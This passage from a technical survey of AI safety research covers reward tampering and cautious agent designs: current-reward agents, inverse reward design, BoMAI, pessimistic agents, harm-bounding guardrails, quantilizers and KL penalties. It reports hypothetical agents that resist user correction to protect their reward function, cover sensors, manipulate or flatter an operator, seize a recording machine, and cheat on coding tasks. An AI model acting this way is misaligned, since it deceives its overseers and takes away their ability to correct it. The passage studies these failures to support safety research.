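In the paper's example, a robot gets a high observed reward for standing in the shower. Suppose baking cakes gives the same observed reward, 0.9 per step, but one of the two readings is wrong. Either the water has corrupted the shower reading and showering is truly worth 0.1, or the baking reading is wrong and baking is truly worth 0.1. A robot that always bakes loses 0.8 per step if the baking reading is wrong, and one that always showers loses the same amount if the shower reading is wrong. If the robot divides its time equally, it loses 0.4 per step in either case, which is the best it can guarantee.

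The paper describes this result as unsurprising. If any corruption is possible, the observed reward provides no information about the true reward, so no learning method can recover one from the other. The theorem therefore requires designers to state which corruptions they are ruling out.

One useful assumption is that the agent can learn about a situation without being in it. Everitt and colleagues mention feedback on hypothetical situations, or decoupled feedback. If water distorts readings only in the shower, a robot that asks about showers from the kitchen gets an undistorted answer. In Cohen's terms, however, that answer must still reach the robot through some physical channel, and the robot can be uncertain whether its goal is a truthful answer or the arrival of a favourable one.

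### Judging plans by the current reward function

Instead of trying to make tampering impossible, designers can try to remove the agent's reason for it. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, such as editing the program that computes the reward, from tampering with its inputs, such as covering the camera. For the program, their remedy is to let the agent judge future states by the reward function it has now. A standard agent that makes a decision at time k maximises the sum over future steps

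Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state at time t and Θ_t the reward function in force at that time. The altered agent maximises Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead. If it rewrites its reward function so that everything scores the maximum, the present function still judges the resulting future, and finds nothing in it to reward. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

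The result depends on whether the agent anticipates that its later self may have a different reward function. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, worth +1 each, and no rocks, worth −1 each, but the initial reward function swaps these values. A user standing on the agent's path corrects the function if the agent passes by. Some tiles also flip the two values when the agent steps on them. On a grid with one diamond and two rocks, the agents end up as follows.

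| Agent | Behaviour | Reward per step by the function then in force | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both values to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses current function, anticipates changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses current function, ignores changes | Passes the user, leaves the tiles alone, collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

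An agent that anticipates changes protects its present reward function, even against correction, so that it will keep pursuing the same goal. In this example it does worse than the standard agent. An agent that ignores changes plans as if it would follow its present reward function forever, so it has no incentive to cause or prevent an update. However, it also does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents, and it may waste time pushing rocks into the goal area and then pushing them out again after the correction. Everitt and colleagues think that some common learning algorithms, including Q-learning, may naturally be indifferent to changes in this way.

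The proof that such an agent has no reason to influence its reward function requires two conditions. First, the function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if others can read the function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Second, the function must score states of the world, not future reward functions. Even when both conditions hold, the agent still maximises its current reward function, so a misspecified reward stays misspecified.

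This remedy does not work for Cohen's camera. The reward function there is "the number in the image", so an agent that judges the future by that function still has an incentive to put a 1 in the image. For this case, Everitt and colleagues turn to a proposal by Hibbard that bases reward on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than on its observations. An agent that tapes a 1 over its lens then gains nothing, because it still believes that the box shows 0.8.

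To make this work, a designer has to find the relevant belief inside the agent. One model may represent 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), and further training can change the encoding. The agent must also be indifferent to future changes in its own model, or it will resist them as it resisted the user. If the reward function decodes some beliefs incorrectly, the agent can seek out those beliefs. The agent's observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, whether it has done the task, because it cannot form a belief about something it has no way of finding out.

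### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Another approach gives the agent no fixed reward function to protect or to exploit. In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent treats the reward function that the designer wrote as a clue to the true one. It assumes that the designer chose the function because it led to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

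P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) · P(true reward)

and the likelihood is higher the better the behaviour that the stated reward produces, in those situations, when we score it by the true reward.

Suppose a designer has to choose between a reward that makes a robot clean the kitchen and one that makes it clean the bedroom. The robot models the designer as choosing each reward with probability proportional to e^v, where v is the true value of the result. At first, it considers it equally likely that cleaning the kitchen is worth 3 and the bedroom 2, or the reverse. If the kitchen is worth more, the designer picks the kitchen reward with probability e³/(e³ + e²), or about 73%. If the bedroom is worth more, that probability is about 27%. A robot that receives the kitchen reward therefore becomes about 73% confident that the kitchen is worth more.

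Suppose the stated reward also gives 10 for entering a cellar, but the designer was thinking of a house without one. The entry for the cellar made no difference to behaviour in that house, so it has the same likelihood whatever the cellar's true reward is, and the robot's prior over that reward stays the same. If the prior gives equal probability to 10, 0 and −10, the expected reward is 0, and the robot stays in the kitchen. If it gives 12 a probability of one third and 0 a probability of two thirds, the expected reward is 4, and the robot heads for the cellar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined the inference with risk-averse planning.

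The same reasoning looks promising for the camera. The designers wanted high numbers when nothing covered the lens, which gives the agent no evidence about the value of a covered lens. Everitt and colleagues analyse a broad family of agents that learn the intended reward directly from data, which can include stated reward functions. Such an agent cannot tamper with the true reward, which is by definition a fact about what people want. Under conditions like those for the current-function agent, its only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, it goes to the user as soon as it can and then collects diamonds.

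Cohen is less hopeful about this family of methods. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers a goal from human actions, which it sees only because a machine records them. The agent could hypothesize that people acted to bring about good results, or that they acted to get human-like actions entered into the machine, since that also reliably happened. An agent that adopted the second hypothesis would take over the machine. Cohen allows that a prior might more easily rule out the second hypothesis than the corresponding one about reward.

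The two analyses do not really contradict each other. Everitt and colleagues let the designer specify the possible goals and how data bear on them. Cohen's problem cannot arise if "having certain data entered" is not among those goals, but it can if the agent forms its own hypotheses about what people want, as a very capable agent might.

In either case, the agent depends heavily on the designer's specification, because nobody ever observes the true reward and the agent therefore cannot learn from experience how the data relate to it. If the likelihood is wrong, the agent may treat a correction as uninformative and continue as before. It may also go too far to get information, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates its user.

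Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that needs no likelihood. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and maximises that function. In the grid, the harmless policy is to go to the user and stay there, and the predicted reward function is the one for diamonds. This agent gains nothing by manipulating the user. But it can ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy, such as one prompted by something the agent has just done. They suggest making such agents indifferent to changes in the learning process, so that the user can switch them to simply obeying the current reward function if the inference goes wrong.

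### A sealed agent with short episodes

The remaining remedy lets the agent believe the camera hypothesis but tries to make that belief harmless. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes BoMAI, a boxed, myopic AI. Cohen explained in his interview that the agent and a human operator are together in a sealed room. The agent can only display text, and the operator asks questions and enters rewards for good answers. The episode ends before the door opens, and the agent maximises only the reward within the current episode.

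Earlier proposals for confining an AI left the person it talks to outside the box, so the agent could persuade that person to act on its behalf. Here the operator can do nothing in the outside world until the episode is over, and by then the agent has no more reward to gain. A monitor ends the episode early if it detects that information might be leaking from the room. The agent can still learn when episodes are short, because it can use data from all past episodes to refine its predictions without caring about reward in any future one.

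According to the paper's results, the agent will, in the limit, solve tasks at least as well as humans and will not seek power outside the room. The results do not cover its behavior before it has learned enough, and the algorithm is intractable as it stands.

Tampering can still happen inside the room. The agent may flatter or manipulate the operator into entering high rewards for false answers. Cohen considers this bad but not a disaster, since the damage stops at "the brain of the operator", and developers could keep adjusting the system until the answers improved. He is right that the agent would have no motive to plant a plan for after the episode. But the operator leaves with the agent's answers, and the agent was rewarded for how those answers looked to someone who could not check them against the outside world. A flawed bridge or drug design that persuades the operator can do harm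 even if the agent has no goals outside the room. Sealing the room also limits how useful the agent can be, because everything it contributes has to pass through one person's understanding.

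## Planning for the worst plausible environment

BoMAI has no incentive to harm anyone outside its room because nothing there can affect its reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can act outside such a room. It is a Bayesian planner like AIXI, but it plans for the worst of its plausible hypotheses about the environment instead of their average. It leaves anything unprecedented to a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, so its designers do not need to list what could go wrong.

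### How the agent chooses

At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its environment hypotheses by posterior weight.
2. It takes hypotheses from the top of the ranking until their total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how pessimistic the agent is.
3. It calculates each policy's value under every hypothesis in this top set. The lowest of these is the policy's pessimistic value.
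4. It selects the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
5. It either follows this policy or lets the mentor choose the action.

Suppose a cleaning robot could stick to its usual routine or try mixing two cleaning products.

| Hypothesis about the mixture | Posterior weight | Value of usual routine | Value of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans much better | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Cleans slightly better | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
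| Gives off toxic gas | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent averages the last column, gets 0.86 and mixes the products. With β at 0.95, the top set contains only two hypotheses and the pessimistic value of mixing is 0.8, so the robot still mixes them. With β at 0.97, the top set also includes the toxic gas hypothesis and the value of mixing drops to 0, so the robot keeps to its routine. Pessimism therefore protects against a danger only if the top set contains a hypothesis that predicts it.

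To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent also needs a posterior over models of the mentor's policy. It draws one mentor model and one environment at random from its posteriors and calculates X, the value of following that model in that environment. It defers if X is greater than Y + Z, where Y is the pessimistic value of its own best policy and Z is a positive random number. It also defers whenever Y is 0. If Y is 0.7, X is 0.9 and Z is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent has a 10% chance of deferring.

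### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's classes contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy is at least that of the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.

To see why, suppose that a pair of models, one of the environment and one of the mentor, keeps a substantial weight and predicts clearly more reward than the agent's own policy collects. The agent will repeatedly sample this pair and often defer, so it will keep observing the results of the mentor's actions. The hypotheses in the top set all become accurate about whatever the agent keeps observing. The pessimistic value of the mentor's policy therefore approaches its true value, and because the agent chooses the policy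 with the highest pessimistic value, it does at least as well as the mentor. The pair then no longer predicts a clear advantage, and the agent no longer has a reason to defer.

### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

The safety theorem concerns an event E, such as "the robot has just mixed the two products". Formally, E is a set of histories that end with an action. The theorem says that

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c · w(μ))

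where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ. The other factor, c, belongs to a hypothetical copy of μ. The copy behaves exactly like μ until E happens, and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Its prior weight is c times that of μ.

Until E happens, μ and its copy predict the same percepts, so the ratio of their weights stays at c. While the copy is in the top set, any policy that immediately causes E has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent therefore does not cause E itself. It prefers a policy with a positive pessimistic value, and if there is none, Y is 0 and the agent defers.

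The copy must be in the top set when its posterior weight is more than 1 − β, because all the other hypotheses then have a total weight below β. The agent can therefore cause E only if the posterior weight of μ has dropped to (1 − β)/c or less.

Such a drop is unlikely because evidence tends to favour the true environment, μ. The reciprocal of its posterior weight never rises in expectation. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a share price. If a share had more than a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its current price, you could make an expected profit by buying it and selling at that price. So the chance that the weight of μ ever falls to 1/k of its prior value is at most 1/k. Setting k to c · w(μ)/(1 − β) gives the theorem.

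The copy must also be in the model class. Cohen and Hutter use the class of all environments that a program can simulate within chosen time and memory limits, and require that a program can recognise the event E within similar limits. Designers need to set an upper limit on how hard the event is to recognise, but they don't need to describe it. Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead" in a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020).

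### The price of a small failure probability

Suppose the designers accept a failure probability of 0.001, the true environment has a prior weight of 0.01, and the event takes 20 bits to describe, so that c is about 2^−20, or one in a million. Then 1 − β can be at most 0.001 × 2^−20 × 0.01, or about 10^−11, so the agent has to plan for the worst case over at least 99.999999999% of its beliefs.

| Relative weight of copy, c | Prior weight of true environment | Largest 1 − β |
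|---|---|---|
| 2^−20 | 0.5 | 5 × 10^−10 |
| 2^−20 | 0.01 | 10^−11 |
| 2^−40 | 0.01 | 9 × 10^−18 |
| 2^−20 | 2^−1000 | 10^−310 |

A single value of β covers every event whose copy has a relative weight of at least c. The total probability of failure is the same as for one event, because every failure requires the same rare drop in the weight of μ.

The last row describes an environment with a 1,000-bit program under AIXI's prior. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions at first, then using the resulting posterior as the prior. If this raised the weight of μ from 2^−1000 to 0.5, the requirement would relax from the one in the last row to the one in the first. But mentor-led experience cannot improve c, because the copy makes the same predictions as μ as long as the mentor avoids E. It also cannot distinguish μ from environments that differ only in how they respond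 to actions the mentor never takes.

This much pessimism rules out many harmless actions. Once the weight of μ is close to 1, a β of 1 − 10^−11 keeps every copy with a relative weight above 10^−11 in the top set. The agent then leaves to its mentor every new event that can be described in up to about 36 bits, including any useful ones.

michaelcohen concedes that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism we could trust, and that it might never become much better than a human. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah adds that such an agent might always defer. The theorem on deferral rules this out for every β below 1, but it sets no time limit, so in practice the agent could defer throughout its working life.

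Cohen and Hutter argue that people often overlook patterns in their surroundings that are 99% likely to be real, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit them. This is plausible, but the safety calculation above requires far more than 99% pessimism, and people probably overlook far fewer patterns that are 99.999999999% likely to be real. The argument that the agent would be useful therefore applies to very different values of β than the argument that it would be safe.

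### Reward tampering needs less pessimism

Much milder pessimism might be enough to prevent reward tampering. In the earlier example of the box and the camera, a Bayesian agent gains by covering the lens with paper to find out which hypothesis is right. If the pessimistic agent has both hypotheses in its top set, the value it assigns to covering the lens is at most the value under the box hypothesis, where the paper changes nothing. If the box hypothesis has a posterior weight of 0.1, any β above 0.9 keeps it in the set.

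Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and do not claim to have settled the matter. One weakness is that an accident, such as glare on the lens, could refute a box hypothesis that allows for no errors, and the agent would then stop expecting tampering to be useless. The safety theorem would still apply, because the first deliberate covering of the lens is an unprecedented event, but it would require the much higher β.

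### The coin-flip mentor

Cohen and Hutter show that a very pessimistic agent does not just imitate its mentor. In their example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75.

The agent has to match this value in the limit from every point in time, including the moments just before it picks tails. From such a moment, the best sequence in which heads never outnumber tails alternates between the two, starting with tails. With a discount factor of 0.9, this sequence is worth only about 0.737, because the lower reward comes first in each pair. The agent must therefore choose heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is.

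An observer who counts the heads will eventually be 99% sure that the coin is not fair. This event, E, is certain to happen with the agent, but would have only a small probability with the mentor alone. The safety theorem also applies to E, so with a high enough β the agent almost never makes the choice that triggers it. Together, the two theorems imply that the mentor almost always makes that choice, by tossing one more head after a long history that the agent has tilted towards heads.

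The assumption that the mentor never causes a catastrophe must therefore hold in situations that the agent has brought about, as well as those the mentor would reach if it were in charge from the start. The mentor may not recognise how close to disaster the agent has brought them. The guarantee is stronger for actions that the mentor would never take. Cohen and Hutter prove that, as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action goes to 0, provided that a program can identify these actions within the limits of the model class.

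### Where the assumptions could fail

If the true environment μ is not in the model class, the theorem gives no protection, because μ has no prior weight and no copy. A very large class makes this less likely but also lowers the prior weight of each environment.

The theorem covers actions that cause E immediately, but the agent might still start something that leads to E a year later. Taking an action that will probably cause E is also an event, and the theorem covers it if a program can recognise it in time. But michaelcohen notes that this event may lie outside the complexity class that contains E, since recognising it requires predicting the future of the true environment.

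Only the performance results assume that actual rewards are above zero; the safety theorem holds without this assumption. The agent defers whenever its pessimistic value is 0. If actual rewards can also be 0, it may never become confident that it can do better, and may keep deferring.

The agent is computationally tractable only for very simple model classes. For larger ones, michaelcohen suggests replacing the exact minimum with an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. Nobody has shown that the safety theorem still holds with this substitution, and the agent would be unprotected if the adversary missed the one relevant model.

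The performance theorem compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object that an agent can meet this standard even after ruining its prospects, as it can with asymptotic optimality. They instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state and compare the separate trajectories that follow. By this stricter measure, their agent's average loss per step goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help, even if some mistakes are irreversible and the number of states is infinite.

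To get this result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure how similar two states are and that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. The agent asks for help in states unlike any it has seen. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studied when an agent can formally guarantee that it avoids irreparable harm. The 2025 result also covers reward, but learning can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe a state, the bound on total regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. With n = 10, reducing the bound on average regret tenfold takes 10^22 times as many steps.

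### A large imagined loss instead of a minimum

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from an ordinary Bayesian average over hypotheses. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent avoids trying something new because, by its own estimate, it could gain little and might receive −L.

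If the agent gives probability p to receiving a reward of −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. A mentor chooses the next action whenever the value of the agent's best policy is −1 or lower. With L at a million, a probability of two in a million is enough for a mentor to take over. The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor at random times, for a stretch of steps, so that it can learn from the mentors.

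The agent uses AIXI's class of all computable environments, which always includes some where a simple new event is the start of permanent loss. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

for some constant C, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. This guarantee has no failure probability and, unlike the 2020 bound, does not depend on the complexity of the true environment. It also extends beyond the first occurrence. If L is 1,000 times larger than the condition requires, the event has to happen at least 36 times before the agent's own policy can cause it.

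The performance result is also stronger in form, because it covers several mentors and includes a rate. The number of the first T steps at which the agent is clearly worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any positive ε. With a discount factor of 0.9, the random handovers account for about 19% of actions around the millionth step and 3% around the billionth.

However, complexity now weakens the performance bound instead of the safety bound. The expected number of steps at which the agent defers for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w(μ)). With L at 2^20, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 1,000-bit environment, that limit is about 7 billion steps. The bound on the agent's shortfall relative to its mentors includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), which alone makes the bound uninformative until about 10^38 steps for the same L. The agent may learn much faster, but the theorem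 does not show it.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent is not computable and that it cannot tell good novelty from bad. The agent may never achieve a result that requires more skill than any mentor has and that a short program can recognise. It might also build a successor without the same safeguards, and a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks may approximate the required kind of prediction well enough for a practical version, but they have not tested one.

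### Limiting the probability of harm

A guardrail can apply the same caution to an agent of any design by estimating the harm a proposed action might do and blocking the action if the estimate is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how such a guardrail can limit the true probability of harm without knowing which theory of the world is correct.

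They rank theories by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of all theories down to and including itself. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

The proof uses the same argument about share prices. The true theory's posterior weight is unlikely ever to fall below δ times its prior weight, so the true theory will probably stay among those kept. As long as it does, the maximum is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

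In the cleaning example, suppose the three hypotheses put the probability of harm from mixing at 0.1%, 1% and 90%. The weighted average is under 4%, so a guardrail that blocks actions above 5% would allow mixing if it used the average. With α at 0.03, all three hypotheses remain, the highest estimate is 90%, and the guardrail blocks the action. With α at 0.05, the toxic gas hypothesis is excluded, the highest estimate falls to 1%, and the guardrail allows mixing.

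For a failure probability of 0.001 and a prior weight of 0.01, α must be below 10^−5, compared with 10^−11 for 1 − β in the pessimistic agent. The difference comes from the factor of 2^−20 for the copy. Bengio and colleagues do not need a copy because their theories already include a variable for harm. Somebody therefore has to supply data or a specification that defines harm for the system, which the pessimistic agent does not require.

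They also derive a simpler bound, which uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability. This bound holds after some unknown amount of data if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An agent's experience seldom meets this condition because its actions affect what it observes next.

In a small experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards. A reward above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the episode. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little, while α close to 1 led to frequent explosions. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average, sometimes better, sometimes worse. Because there were 1,024 equally likely theories, even a 90% guarantee requires α below about 0.0001,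 which is so close to 0 that the agent could do almost nothing.

The threshold for blocking also matters. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities would fail if it allowed actions with a 10% chance of harm, because 25 such actions in a row have a 93% chance of causing harm at least once.

The camera problem also has a counterpart here. One theory may set the harm variable to 1 when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories as long as the recording works. It can then block the first attempt to tamper with the record, if the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

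*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes extending this caution to the meaning of the safety rules, so that the guardrail can block an action if it would be harmful under any reasonable interpretation of them. A practical version would have to estimate the posterior with a neural network, and the agent might learn to find actions whose harm the network underestimates.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a related danger, that the network itself might come to underestimate harm in pursuit of some goal. They propose training it only to explain a fixed set of data and never rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. For its underestimates of harm to lead to disaster, the network would have to make coordinated errors across many questions. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a network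 that makes such errors, assuming that these patterns of error are rare among the networks training could start from and that training does not systematically favour them.

The result applies to an idealised training process, and the paper gives requirements for preparing the data rather than a finished method. It also measures safety against the Bayesian posterior rather than the truth. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a network that matches the posterior perfectly will still allow the harmful action.

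## Keeping the agent close to a known policy

Pessimism protects an agent only if its model class contains the true environment. Designers can also limit harm by keeping the agent close to a base policy that people already trust, which requires no model of the environment's dangers. The proxy reward then determines only how and how far the agent departs from that policy.

### Choosing at random from the best actions

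Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which she presented in 2016, ranks the base policy's actions by the proxy and picks at random from the best fraction q. If q is 0.01, the agent samples from the top 1% of what the base policy would do. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, describes a quantilizer based on human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

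Suppose the base policy takes action a with probability p(a), and the action does harm c(a), which is never negative. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q. Therefore

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a) · c(a)

If the base policy's expected harm is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. The bound holds however badly the proxy ranks the actions.

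The robot drawn to the cellar reaches this limit exactly. As before, the three rooms are worth 3, 2 and 2. The cellar is worth 0, but the proxy scores it at 10, and the base policy enters it once in 10,000 steps. If we count the overestimate of 10 as the harm of a visit, the base policy's expected harm is 0.001 per step.

| Fraction q | Share of steps in the cellar | Proxy reward | Expected harm | True reward |
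|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.01% | 2.33 | 0.001 | 2.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.03% | 3.00 | 0.003 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 3.07 | 0.1 | 2.97 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 3.70 | 1 | 2.70 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

*Explained simply quantilizers* notes that a designer can adjust q to suit their tolerance for risk. In this example, any q from 0.01 to 0.3 gets nearly all the achievable reward.

No other method offers the same guarantee with a higher proxy reward. If a policy took some action with more than 1/q times its base probability, all the harm might come from that action, and the policy would break the bound. A policy that meets the bound for every possible harm must therefore keep each action's probability at or below 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer gets the most proxy reward within those limits by giving each action as much probability as its limit allows, starting with the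 highest-ranked, until no probability is left.

*When to use quantilization* describes the setting in which this guarantee makes sense. The true reward is the stated reward plus an unstated part that can only lower it. A teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but should remember to penalise the mistakes they often make themselves.

The design also addresses an objection to agents that aim only for a good enough score. Such an agent might reach its target by building a maximiser. If the base policy would do this once in a billion choices, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would do it at most once in 10 million.

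### Rare disasters and repeated choices

The guarantee depends on how safe the base policy is. Suppose the base policy is a coding model that cheats on 1% of its tasks, and cheating always gets the top score. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 then cheats every time. Rare but grave harms are also a problem. If the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that counts as a harm of one million, its expected harm is 1, and the same quantilizer's expected harm can be as high as 100.

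MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor of 1/q can apply at every choice. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, each with a base probability of 1%. The base policy completes the sequence once in a million attempts, but an agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01 may complete it every time.

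The agent could instead quantilize once, over whole plans, which restores the original bound but gains much less proxy reward. If a plan consists of 10,000 steps with independent, normally distributed proxy rewards, the top 1% of plans beat the average by only 0.027 standard deviations per step, compared with 2.67 if the agent chooses from the top 1% of actions at each step.

### What a KL penalty does

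With the usual KL penalty for language models, training aims to maximise

E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the trained policy, π₀ the base policy, U the proxy reward and β the strength of the penalty. The best policy reweights the base policy exponentially:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(U(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π\*.

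For the cleaning robot, this gives:

| Penalty strength β | Share of steps in the cellar | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.49 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 16% | 3.76 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 9.97 | 0.01 |

Weakening the penalty by a factor of four takes the robot from a small improvement to almost complete failure. The quantilizer did better here because it uses only the order of the proxy's scores. If the proxy gave the cellar 100 instead of 10, the quantilizer would behave the same way, but with a KL penalty and β at 2, the robot would spend practically all its time in the cellar.

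A fixed KL budget has a similar weakness, because it limits the average change in log-probability and not the change for each action. If an event has probability p₀ under the base policy, a budget of K nats lets the agent raise it to any p that satisfies

p · ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ K

A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from its base policy can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 76%. Even 1 nat allows a probability of 9.5%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 diverges from its base policy by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, and keeps the event's probability to at most one in 10,000. Another policy with the same divergence could raise it to 38%.

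### Heavy-tailed errors defeat the penalty

The case of a cellar worth 100 suggests what happens when very large errors are possible. Kwa and colleagues, whose results on selecting options above a threshold appear in an earlier section, address this in their main theorem. If the base policy's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

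The proof constructs such a policy. It follows the base policy almost always, but raises the probability of a proxy reward above t to c/t. The average proxy reward then rises by at least about c, because a gain of t or more arrives with probability c/t. The cost in KL is roughly

(c/t) · ln(1/probability that the base policy exceeds t)

For a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. For an exponential tail, the divergence levels off, and for a normal tail it keeps growing.

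Suppose the proxy reward under the base policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and c is 10. The average proxy reward then rises by about 15 in every row of the next table.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, base policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

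In the last row, the new policy behaves like the base policy 99,999 times in 100,000. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small change in policy can hardly affect its average, and the whole gain in proxy reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". A larger β does not prevent this, because with a heavy-tailed proxy, Z is infinite for every β and the objective has no maximum.

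The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an agent trained with a fixed β would increase both the reward and the KL, which could still raise the true reward. They worry more about training with a cap on KL, because once the proxy reward is large, an agent under a cap gains more by making its rare errors more extreme than by giving good answers.

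If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the penalty works. The weight exp(U/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error, so optimisation raises each separately. If the true reward and the error are both normal with variance 1 and β is 0.5, the best policy is 4 nats from the base policy and raises the proxy reward by 4 and the true reward by 2.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that if the true reward has no upper limit, it grows without bound as β falls to zero. They state this for all light-tailed errors, but it holds only when the tails are thinner than any exponential. If the error is exponential with variance 1 and the true reward is standard normal, there is no best policy once β falls to 1, and the true reward never rises above 1.

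### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They also generated 16,000 shorter texts with a chat model, Llama 7B-chat, and scored them with Starling.

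The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's on the written texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The written texts are the more relevant test because they resemble what a real base policy produces.

Random samples seldom include extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, but the chat model has only about an e^−1340 probability of producing it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Selecting the best of many ordinary answers would raise the reward far more for the same KL.

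This is good evidence that those two models do not allow catastrophic Goodhart within any practical KL budget, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. The search covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and both models are small by current standards. The tests also measured the proxy reward, not its error, and could not show whether the error is independent of the true reward.

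Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap can misspecify the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid huge losses beyond the cap. A cap also doesn't make the proxy safe. The cleaning robot's proxy never exceeded 10, but the robot still went to the cellar when the KL penalty was weak.

### A penalty on where the agent goes

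Laidlaw and colleagues define a correlated proxy as one whose correlation r with the true reward is positive over the state-action pairs the base policy visits, and they derive a different penalty from this definition. Their bound compares how often the agent's policy and the base policy visit each state-action pair, using occupancy measures μ and μ₀ that each sum to 1.

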